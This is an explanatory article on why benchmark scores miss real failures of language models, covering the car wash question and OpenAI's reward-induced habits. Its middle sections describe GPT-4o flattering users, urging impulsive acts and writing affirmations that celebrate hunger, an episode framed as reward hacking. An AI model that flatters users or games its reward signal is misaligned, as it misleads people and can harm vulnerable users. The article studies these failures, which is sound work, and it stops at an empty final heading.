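# Unexpected failures of large language models, and why benchmark scores do not predict them

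## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Such models answer questions and write software. When developers connect them to tools, the models also work as agents, which take a series of actions such as running code or sending messages. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The leading models score very highly on many benchmarks, yet some of them have failed in use in ways their developers did not foresee, from answering easy questions wrongly to behaving in ways nobody meant to train. Understanding how both can be true requires knowing roughly how a model is made and what a benchmark score averages.

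### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In the first major stage, pre-training, the developer gives the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly text for a language model, and has it predict what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has no consistent way of answering questions.

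Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and each one receives a numerical reward. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer, or, for mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check of the result. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the test results satisfy them, and then build the model into a product with filters, web access and a chat window. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such parts.

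Developers shape a model's behaviour through examples and rewards rather than programming what it should do in each situation, so they have to test it to find out how it behaves. A habit rewarded in training may appear in situations where it is unwanted, and developers will discover this before release only if a test happens to include those situations.

### Items, scores and rankings

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the structure that most AI tests share. The tester chooses tasks, runs the system on multiple instances of each, scores each instance (in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong) and averages the scores. For a language model, an instance, or item, may be a multiple-choice science question, a programming problem with automatic checks, or an open request whose answer a second model grades against a list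 of criteria.

A benchmark score depends partly on the tester's choices. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes that how repeated attempts are combined changes what the test measures. A model that solves a problem once in five tries scores 100% if one success is enough, but 20% if the tries are averaged. The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, averages across them, so understanding sports counts for as much as reasoning about causes.

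Aggregate scores still track broad progress well. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orders. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since a recent model beats one from 2019 on almost any test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty, then compares that scale with a separate measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The scale fit this measure well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks that had enough data.

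Benchmarks have also influenced the direction of AI research. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the field began turning to the methods behind today's models after a neural network won the ImageNet picture-labelling benchmark by a wide margin in 2012. Benchmarks are useful for judging whether this year's models are more capable than last year's, but it is harder to tell from an average score whether a model will handle a particular kind of request.

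### The score as an average, and its sampling error

Take a benchmark of n items, with sᵢ the model's score on item i. The reported score is

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The items are only a sample of the questions that the benchmark's makers could have included. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats them as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The mix of inputs in that population is the test distribution, and s̄ is an estimate of the model's average over it. When every item is either right or wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

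SE = √( s̄ (1 − s̄) / n )

A score of 90% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. HumanEval, a widely used coding test, has only 164 problems, so a 90% score on it has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Many differences between rival models are smaller than 2.3 points.

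The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. Reading tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss them all. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The formula also assumes that the items are new to the model. If the questions were in its training data, the score partly reflects memory, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers do not track or disclose such overlap.

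Even a correct error bar has a limited reach. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication of the American standards institute, separates accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The second quantity is harder to pin down, and two models may differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly on the wider set. "Similar" is the word to notice. The sampling error covers further items of the same kind, drawn in the same proportions. Adding items makes the estimate of that one average more precise, and it does nothing for an average over some other mix. (Nor can a thousand items reveal much about a failure that strikes once in a million uses.)

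### When use differs from the test

A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in the test. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify safety claims, applies the term to any systematic difference between the settings in which a model is evaluated and deployed.

Simple arithmetic shows how much damage a shift can do. Suppose a model errs on 5% of common inputs and on 80% of odd ones. If odd inputs make up a share p of the total, its accuracy is

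0.95 (1 − p) + 0.20 p = 0.95 − 0.75 p

Suppose a model answers 95% of ordinary inputs correctly but only 20% of odd ones. If odd inputs make up 1% of a 1,000-item benchmark, the model scores 94.25%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. If odd inputs make up 20% of what users send, the model is right 80% of the time. The gap of more than 14 points is about 19 standard errors, even though the statistics were correct and the model did not change after the test.

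A second model that errs on 5.75% of inputs of each sort would also score 94.25% on the benchmark, and it would still get 94.25% of inputs right in use. The two models would tie on the benchmark, even though one fails users more than three times as often as the other.

The first model's results contained a little evidence of this. Of 1,000 items, about ten would be odd, and the model would get eight of those wrong, along with about fifty of the common ones. Anyone who sorted the errors by type of input would have noticed, provided the items had been labeled by type. Burnell and colleagues describe a real case, a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown found that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, the same system would have scored much higher.

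Language models are similarly uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. An average of the two scores would misstate how accurate the models are for users asking about either country.

### Inputs, qualities and conditions

The arithmetic assumed that the test contained some odd inputs. Often a test leaves out a kind of input altogether, so p is zero and failures on that kind don't affect the score. Missing inputs are one of three gaps between a score and good behaviour in use, and they can be ordinary. The same 2026 report cites work in which accuracy on mathematics problems dropped significantly when researchers added irrelevant information, which real questions contain all the time.

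A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong also doesn't record whether the answer flattered the user or whether the model broke a rule to reach it. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in several common benchmarks by the model tendencies relevant to complying with EU rules on AI. The largest share concerned the tendency to make things up, while lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems got superficial coverage or none. Specialised tests do exist for sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them) and other bad habits, so the finding shows which tests are common rather than what can be tested. Convenience may be part of the reason, as the International Network warns that automatic grading pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

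The remaining gap comes from differences between test conditions and real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a benchmark's tasks as "designed to represent real-world usage", but they usually consist of a complete question and a single answer, with no consequences. In practice, a user may leave out an important fact or misread a correct reply. An agent encounters web pages and files that no tester prepared, and the 2026 edition mentions that a pop-up advertisement could derail an entire task. The deployed model may also differ slightly from the tested one, since providers can serve it in a compressed form or with a shorter input limit. Cues that a test is under way can also change how a model behaves.

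These gaps need different fixes. Adding questions helps with missing inputs, but it will not detect flattery if the scoring rule stays the same. Scoring for flattery will not show what happens when a hurried person passes the answer on to someone else. A test can therefore give a precise score but lack construct validity, the specialists' term for whether a test measures what it is said to measure.

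### Capability and propensity

Benchmarks mostly measure capability, which is what a model can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do when nothing requires a particular response. This is partly why failures so often involve qualities that benchmarks don't score. For example, a model may be able to give honest criticism of a bad business plan but still tend to praise it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success on an item is

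P = σ( a (θ − b) )

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the item and a the sharpness of the transition, while σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ( a (θ − l) ) · σ( a (u − θ) )

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the chance at $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both do worse on average than they could, even if they can calculate what each option is worth.

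The team then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, including risk aversion and willingness to make claims about things the model does not know. Estimates of a tendency from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used to make the estimates, and capability and propensity together predicted better than either alone. However, the team deliberately made the test items easy so that ability would not decide the outcome, and one of the tendencies was a preference for red over blue. The study therefore does not show that the method can forecast how a commercial chatbot will treat a lonely user. Still, it is good evidence that tendencies can be measured and that capability scores do not already capture them.

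Evaluators commonly test capability (what a model can do) separately from propensity (what it tends to do). The International Network's guidance leaves propensity tests out of its scope and devotes a long section to capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings so that a model displays the ability it has. Elicitation is a sensible way to measure capability, but the results are a poor guide to what the model will do for a user who types a careless sentence and changes no settings.

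### What counts as an unexpected failure

For the cases from 2025 and 2026, a failure is unexpected if the developer's own tests before release did not predict it. The tests may have suggested that the failure would not occur, or the developer may have had no relevant test.

By this standard, a failure can be common and still unexpected, such as a habit that appears in half of all conversations but that nobody measured. Invented citations are rare in a well-tested model and can be serious, but they are an expected failure because every developer knows of the problem and tests for it. Severity is not part of the definition, so a trivial verbal tic may count while a grave risk that the developer measured and announced does not. A failure can also be unexpected even if engineers trace its cause within days and the explanation looks obvious afterwards, as long as the tests gave no warning.

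The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what the developer tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about evaluations as limited and inconsistent. Outsiders must often rely on a company's later account, or on how quickly it withdrew a model, to judge whether anyone there expected the problem. People outside the company may also have warned of the problem. Their warning is relevant to whether the developer should have run a test, but not to whether the tests it did run gave any sign of the problem.

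## The car wash question: an easy question that most models got wrong

In mid-February 2026, people began asking chatbots a short question and posting the answers. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post, published on the social network Mastodon on 15 February, recommended walking.

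Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, published a larger test. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model received the question with no other instructions and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models said walk. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right. Opper also sells tools for improving models' answers, so it stood to benefit from a striking result, but it published the data from every run.

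Added up, the ten-run scores come to 106 right answers out of 530, or 20%, which is almost the same as the 11 out of 53 on the single try. The average barely moved, but six of the eleven models that had passed the single try went on to fail at least once. Perplexity's Sonar had passed by arguing that walking burns calories, that food production pollutes, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the ten further runs it repeated the argument and concluded each time that the user should walk. (Ten runs are also too few to establish "always" or "never". A model that is right 80% of the time would still score ten out of ten about once in nine attempts.)

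Some people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had the survey platform Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive and the rest wrongly chose to walk. Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, did about as well. The comparison is rough, since the respondents were choosing between two buttons and had little reason to think hard.

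Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons: the distance is short, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. A few came closer to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash anyway, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

In *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay suggests that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" (the extra text a model can write before it answers) switched off. Opper's results support this only in part. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with thinking on and never with it off. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right all ten times, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was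 right four times. Newer releases did not always do better either. GPT-5 was right seven times, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Someone choosing a model could not have predicted from its size, release date or general benchmark results whether it would say to drive.

### Earlier failures on easy tasks

Researchers had found this sort of gap before. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was identical. They argued that a model trained to predict text leans towards probable outputs even when the task has one correct answer. A year later, Nezhurina and colleagues published the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, which states how many brothers and sisters Alice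 has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Most models of the time got it wrong, and their success rates varied widely when only the numbers changed.

Developers have long since replaced those models, but the idea of a pull towards the usual answer still applies to the car wash question, because people normally recommend walking to a place 50 metres away. In February, nobody had yet measured how that pull interacts with the need to bring the car.

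### How the distance and the car combine

Li and colleagues made that measurement on seven open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and run. With such a model a researcher can read off the probability of each possible next word. The team added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more likely than "drive", and at +2.2 it is about nine times as likely. The team then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

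If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, distance would make no difference to its car wash score. The score would stay below zero in a flat line, because walking there fails at 10 metres just as it does at 100 kilometres. None of the seven models produced a flat line, not even GPT-OSS-120B, whose score was below zero throughout. In each model, the car wash score followed nearly the same curve as the coffee score (the correlations ran from 0.80 to 0.97) but lay lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

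s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift δ | Prefers driving to the car wash from | Prefers driving for coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
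| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

The car's presence in the question shifted all seven models towards driving, but this effect was added to a preference for walking short distances, which was stronger in six of them. Qwen3-32B, for example, still favoured walking to a car wash one kilometre away.

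GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six phrasings of the car wash question that the team tried, but its shift of −2.5 was smaller than that of four models that got the question wrong. It answered correctly because it had little preference for walking to begin with, even for coffee ten metres away. The original question alone would have made it look like the only model that had taken the car into account.

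These scores measure a model's preference before it writes anything, which may differ from its answer in conversation. In Opper's test, where models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once in ten tries. GPT-OSS-20B's score favoured walking for coffee even at 100 kilometres, which would be an odd recommendation from any chatbot. The sweeps also cover only three errands (the others were filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre). They show how answers depend on the question, not what happens inside the model.

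The additive pattern does help explain why ordinary tests had not exposed the problem. When the team varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, or how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, the curves again shared a shape, but this time the shift was large enough for most of the models tested to choose correctly at every value. Weighing cues against each other usually gives the right answer, so models would score highly on a benchmark made of such cases.

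The team also put 500 everyday prompts to 14 models. On the 142 basic scenarios with an unstated requirement, the models averaged 84.2%. They averaged only 61.5% when the requirement was that an object be at the destination, as with the car, compared with between 82% and 93% for the other kinds of requirement. An overall score of 84% largely hides this weakness, just as any average hides failures on unusual inputs.

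### Scoring a question together with its opposite

Li and colleagues argue that collecting more questions like the car wash one and counting the right answers can also mislead. A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or it may favour driving whatever the errand. To find out which, the tester has to ask a second question that removes the requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

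They built 100 such pairs. The two versions of a scenario differ by a word or two, as when a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry, and human raters had to agree that the change reversed the sensible choice. The score for a model is

S = pA − pR

where pA is how often it chooses the demanding option (driving, say) when the requirement applies, and pR is how often it chooses that option when the requirement has been removed. A model that always follows the requirement and never invents it has S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that says "drive" to everything has S = 1 − 1 = 0, though it gets every car wash question right.

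Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the requirement applied, so its pA was 1.00, the highest of the ten models tested. It also chose the demanding option in 18% of trials where nothing called for it. Its paired score is

S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

and that put it fourth. DeepSeek R1 moved the other way. With a pA of 0.96 it was fifth by ordinary accuracy, but a pR of 0.12 gave it 0.84 and second place. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and fell from seventh to ninth. The human raters scored 0.87, which only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded, and even that comparison favours the humans, since the same ratings decided which pairs stayed in the benchmark.

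The exact order of the leading models means little, because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. There is much stronger evidence for the general bias, since all ten models looked better by ordinary accuracy than by paired scoring, and every gap remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A limitation of S is that it counts both errors equally. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to a car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip, so a user might reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 to a model with a slightly higher S.

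The original weakness was still present in July 2026, when the team collected these answers. In scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of samples and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. Opus 4.6 made no such errors. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models said to drive 46% of the time on average.

Automatic grading introduced another problem, because a grading model's instructions often state what the item is testing. When the team gave a grader the hidden requirement for both halves of each pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the half where the requirement did not apply. A grader given only the question, the correct answer and the response made no errors on the same sample.

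### Instructions that seem to fix the problem

Several researchers found that models answer the question correctly more often when instructions are added to it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised its accuracy to 30%. Instructing it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised its accuracy to 85%, apparently because it then had to state the goal before reaching a conclusion. With all the additions together, its accuracy was 100%.

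The improvement did not hold up well in more realistic conditions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same kind of structured instructions. With the instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 further trials. When the instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the sort companies use in products, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other.

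Neither study of such instructions reports results for the other half of the pair, so a model that simply recommended driving more often would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues tried three general-purpose instructions on four models, including "think step by step" and a request to list the conditions for success. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the paired score, by 0.04. On their larger set of prompts, asking Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly in all ten samples from 51% to 58%. But the share fell from 67% to 57% on the prompts with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, so the whole gain came from prompts in which the researchers had removed the requirement.

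### Knowledge that models had and did not use

A model might fail the car wash question because it does not know that a car has to be present to be washed, or because it knows this and doesn't apply it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, each containing figures that could prompt a model to calculate. The requests involve plans such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water and paying with a photograph of banknotes. A good answer points out that the plan cannot work instead of doing the calculation.

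The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this on 54.8% of items, and eight of the twelve did so on less than 30%. These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team designed the benchmark to concentrate failures. They had a strong model attempt each candidate item, kept the ones it got wrong, and rewrote the ones it got right to make the trap harder to spot.

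GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, avoided the trap on 27% of items. On 29% it helped with the impossible task without mentioning the problem, and on the other 44% it mentioned the problem and helped anyway. Wu and colleagues retested four models on items where they had given this last kind of answer, either stating the trap outright or asking about the fact without the story. In both conditions, all four models answered correctly on more than 90% of the items they had failed before.

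This is good evidence that some failures happen because models don't use knowledge they have, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. The team retested answers that had already mentioned the problem, so it is unsurprising that the models knew about it. The team did not put the same questions to models whose answers had missed the trap entirely. Jo's result provides a little evidence about such cases, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could hardly have gone from 0% to 85% without already knowing what a car wash requires.

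Wu and colleagues also report that a short instruction to check feasibility first made the two models they tried substantially better at avoiding traps. But every item in their benchmark is a trap, so a model that had become more likely to question all requests, including sensible ones, would show the same improvement.

### How newer models answer

Newer models usually recommend driving, but some still give either answer. Opper has since set up a site where several models vote on a question. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose driving after a discussion among the models. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which uses the original wording, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose driving, while Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 chose walking. Fable 5 suggested walking there and dropping off the keys.

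Other groups of models answered the same question in Opper polls. In one, all seven said drive, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another, Opus 4.8 again said drive, but GPT-5.5 said walk, citing fuel and health. Each poll records only one answer per model, so the polls cannot show how often any of these models fails. They do show that one correct answer from GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 does not mean the model will answer correctly every time.

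A correct answer is also weaker evidence than it was in February, because the question has spread widely online and newer models may have been trained on it. When Fable 5 answered that the person should drive, it called the problem "a classic trick question". Li and colleagues' tyre shop question and their other less famous errands are now a better test of whether a model notices what the person has to bring.

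### The same question in other words

Fable 5 gave its two answers to slightly different wordings of the question, but each wording was run only once, so the wording may not have caused the difference. Benchmarks normally use one wording per question, so their scores don't show how much the wording matters. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six established tests. The researchers had a language model rephrase each question and used other models to discard versions whose meaning had changed. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with the filtering at least 96.9% of the time. The researchers then recorded the share of wordings that each model answered correctly.

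One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems on which models have scored highly for years. Across 21 models, the median accuracy on the original wording was 93.8%. The median share of problems that a model got right in every wording tested (typically seven) was 77.8%, and the median share it got right in at least one was 97.8%. The typical model could therefore solve about a fifth of the problems in some wordings but not in others. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, that proportion was 55%.

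Part of this is chance, since models can give different answers to the same prompt. To separate chance from the effect of wording, the team gave four models several attempts at each wording on three of the tests. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. The models were mostly small or old, with GPT-5.4-Mini among the newest, and larger models in the same family usually gave more consistent answers on GSM8K, so the 20-point spread may not apply to the best current systems.

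Averaging over several wordings would not remove the difficulty, because two models with the same average can behave differently. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly however they are phrased and never the rest, while model B has an independent 60% chance of answering each wording of any question correctly. Both average 60%. If five people ask the same question, each in different words, the chance that all five get a correct answer is 60% with model A and 0.6⁵, or about 8%, with model B. The chance that at least one of them does is 60% with A and 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, with B.

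Real models also differ in this way, though less sharply. On a test of whether models call software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly equal averages. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. A programmer whose software catches failed calls and retries them with new wording might do better with the smaller model, while someone who asks once and acts on the answer would be better off with GPT-5.4-Mini.

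## Flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5: habits learned from reward signals

The car wash question exposed a weakness that many companies' models shared. OpenAI has described two habits that it unintentionally trained into its own models and later traced largely to the rewards it had used. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, flatter its users. From November 2025, models in the GPT-5 series began putting goblins into their metaphors.

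### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only complimented people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted a Reddit example in which ChatGPT told a user that selling "shit on a stick" was a genius business idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a more troubling case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

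OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations, test sets run without users, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked with the model at length to see how it behaved, which the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly tested for harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, and also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used it.

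The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI launched the model because it had favourable numbers and only vague concerns from testers.

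By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How changes that looked good alone produced flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory of past conversations, and included fresher training data. OpenAI tested such changes separately, and each looked beneficial. In its early assessment, the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

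A simplified example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

R = (1 − w) · p + w · a

where p is the score from the main signal, a is the score for user approval, and w is the weight on approval. Let a frank reply to a bad business plan score p = 1.0 and a = 0.6, and a flattering one p = 0.8 and a = 0.9. The frank reply's advantage is then

0.2 (1 − w) − 0.3 w = 0.2 − 0.5 w

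Training favours frankness as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose that two proposed changes each raise w by 0.25, starting from zero. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores 0.075 higher than the flattering one, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would approve both. With both changes, the frank reply scores 0.05 lower, and training begins to push the model towards flattery.

The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its signals or their weights. Memory and fresher data would not have acted through the reward in this way. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* classifies the episode as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended.

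The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had just trained the model on such ratings, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked.

Users tend to like flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University tested 11 models and ran experiments with about 2,400 people. They found that people trust and prefer a chatbot more when it justifies their convictions, according to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026). Making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference, so a developer who only toned down the compliments would leave much of the problem in place. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate a reply within seconds of reading it, long before they find out whether a business plan it praised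 was any good.

### Whether the flattery was foreseeable

Researchers had been describing sycophancy for years, so OpenAI's statement in its longer account that it "can't predict every issue" is true but fits this case badly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises a 2022 study in which some models matched their answers to the user's views, such as political orientation, in more than 90% of cases. It also cites work by Sharma and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that models repeated users' mistakes and that training on human preferences can favour agreeable answers. In 2024 another group published a test of whether a model drops its first answer after a single challenge from the user.

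OpenAI also knew of the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not become part of the launch process. Georgetown Law points out that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

Running an existing sycophancy test might have wrongly reassured OpenAI. Most of the tests available in April 2025 measured whether a model gave in to the user on factual questions, and a model can stick to the facts while praising everything the user does. Klem and Peters mention that SycEval, a test of factual agreement, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, whereas ELEPHANT, a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, ranked it the least. ELEPHANT came out in May 2025,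 after the rollback.

OpenAI could have tested for flattery without a published benchmark, by showing the old and new versions the same hundred bad plans and comparing how often each praised them. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure, but nobody could have known from the literature that this particular update would cause it, or how severely. A test before launch is meant to find that out. The failure still counts as unexpected in the sense used here, because OpenAI's tests did not predict it. The testers' unease was the closest thing to a warning, although they did not name the problem.

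### Goblins in the GPT-5 series

The second habit, overusing the words "goblin" and "gremlin", was much stranger and nearly harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue it further at that point.

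With GPT-5.4, a few months later, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI looked at where the goblins were appearing and found them concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

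(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The personality's system prompt accounted for some of this. It told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension through its use of language, and those instructions alone might lead a model to mention goblins. To find out whether training had contributed, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors while trying to reward playfulness.

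### How the habit spread

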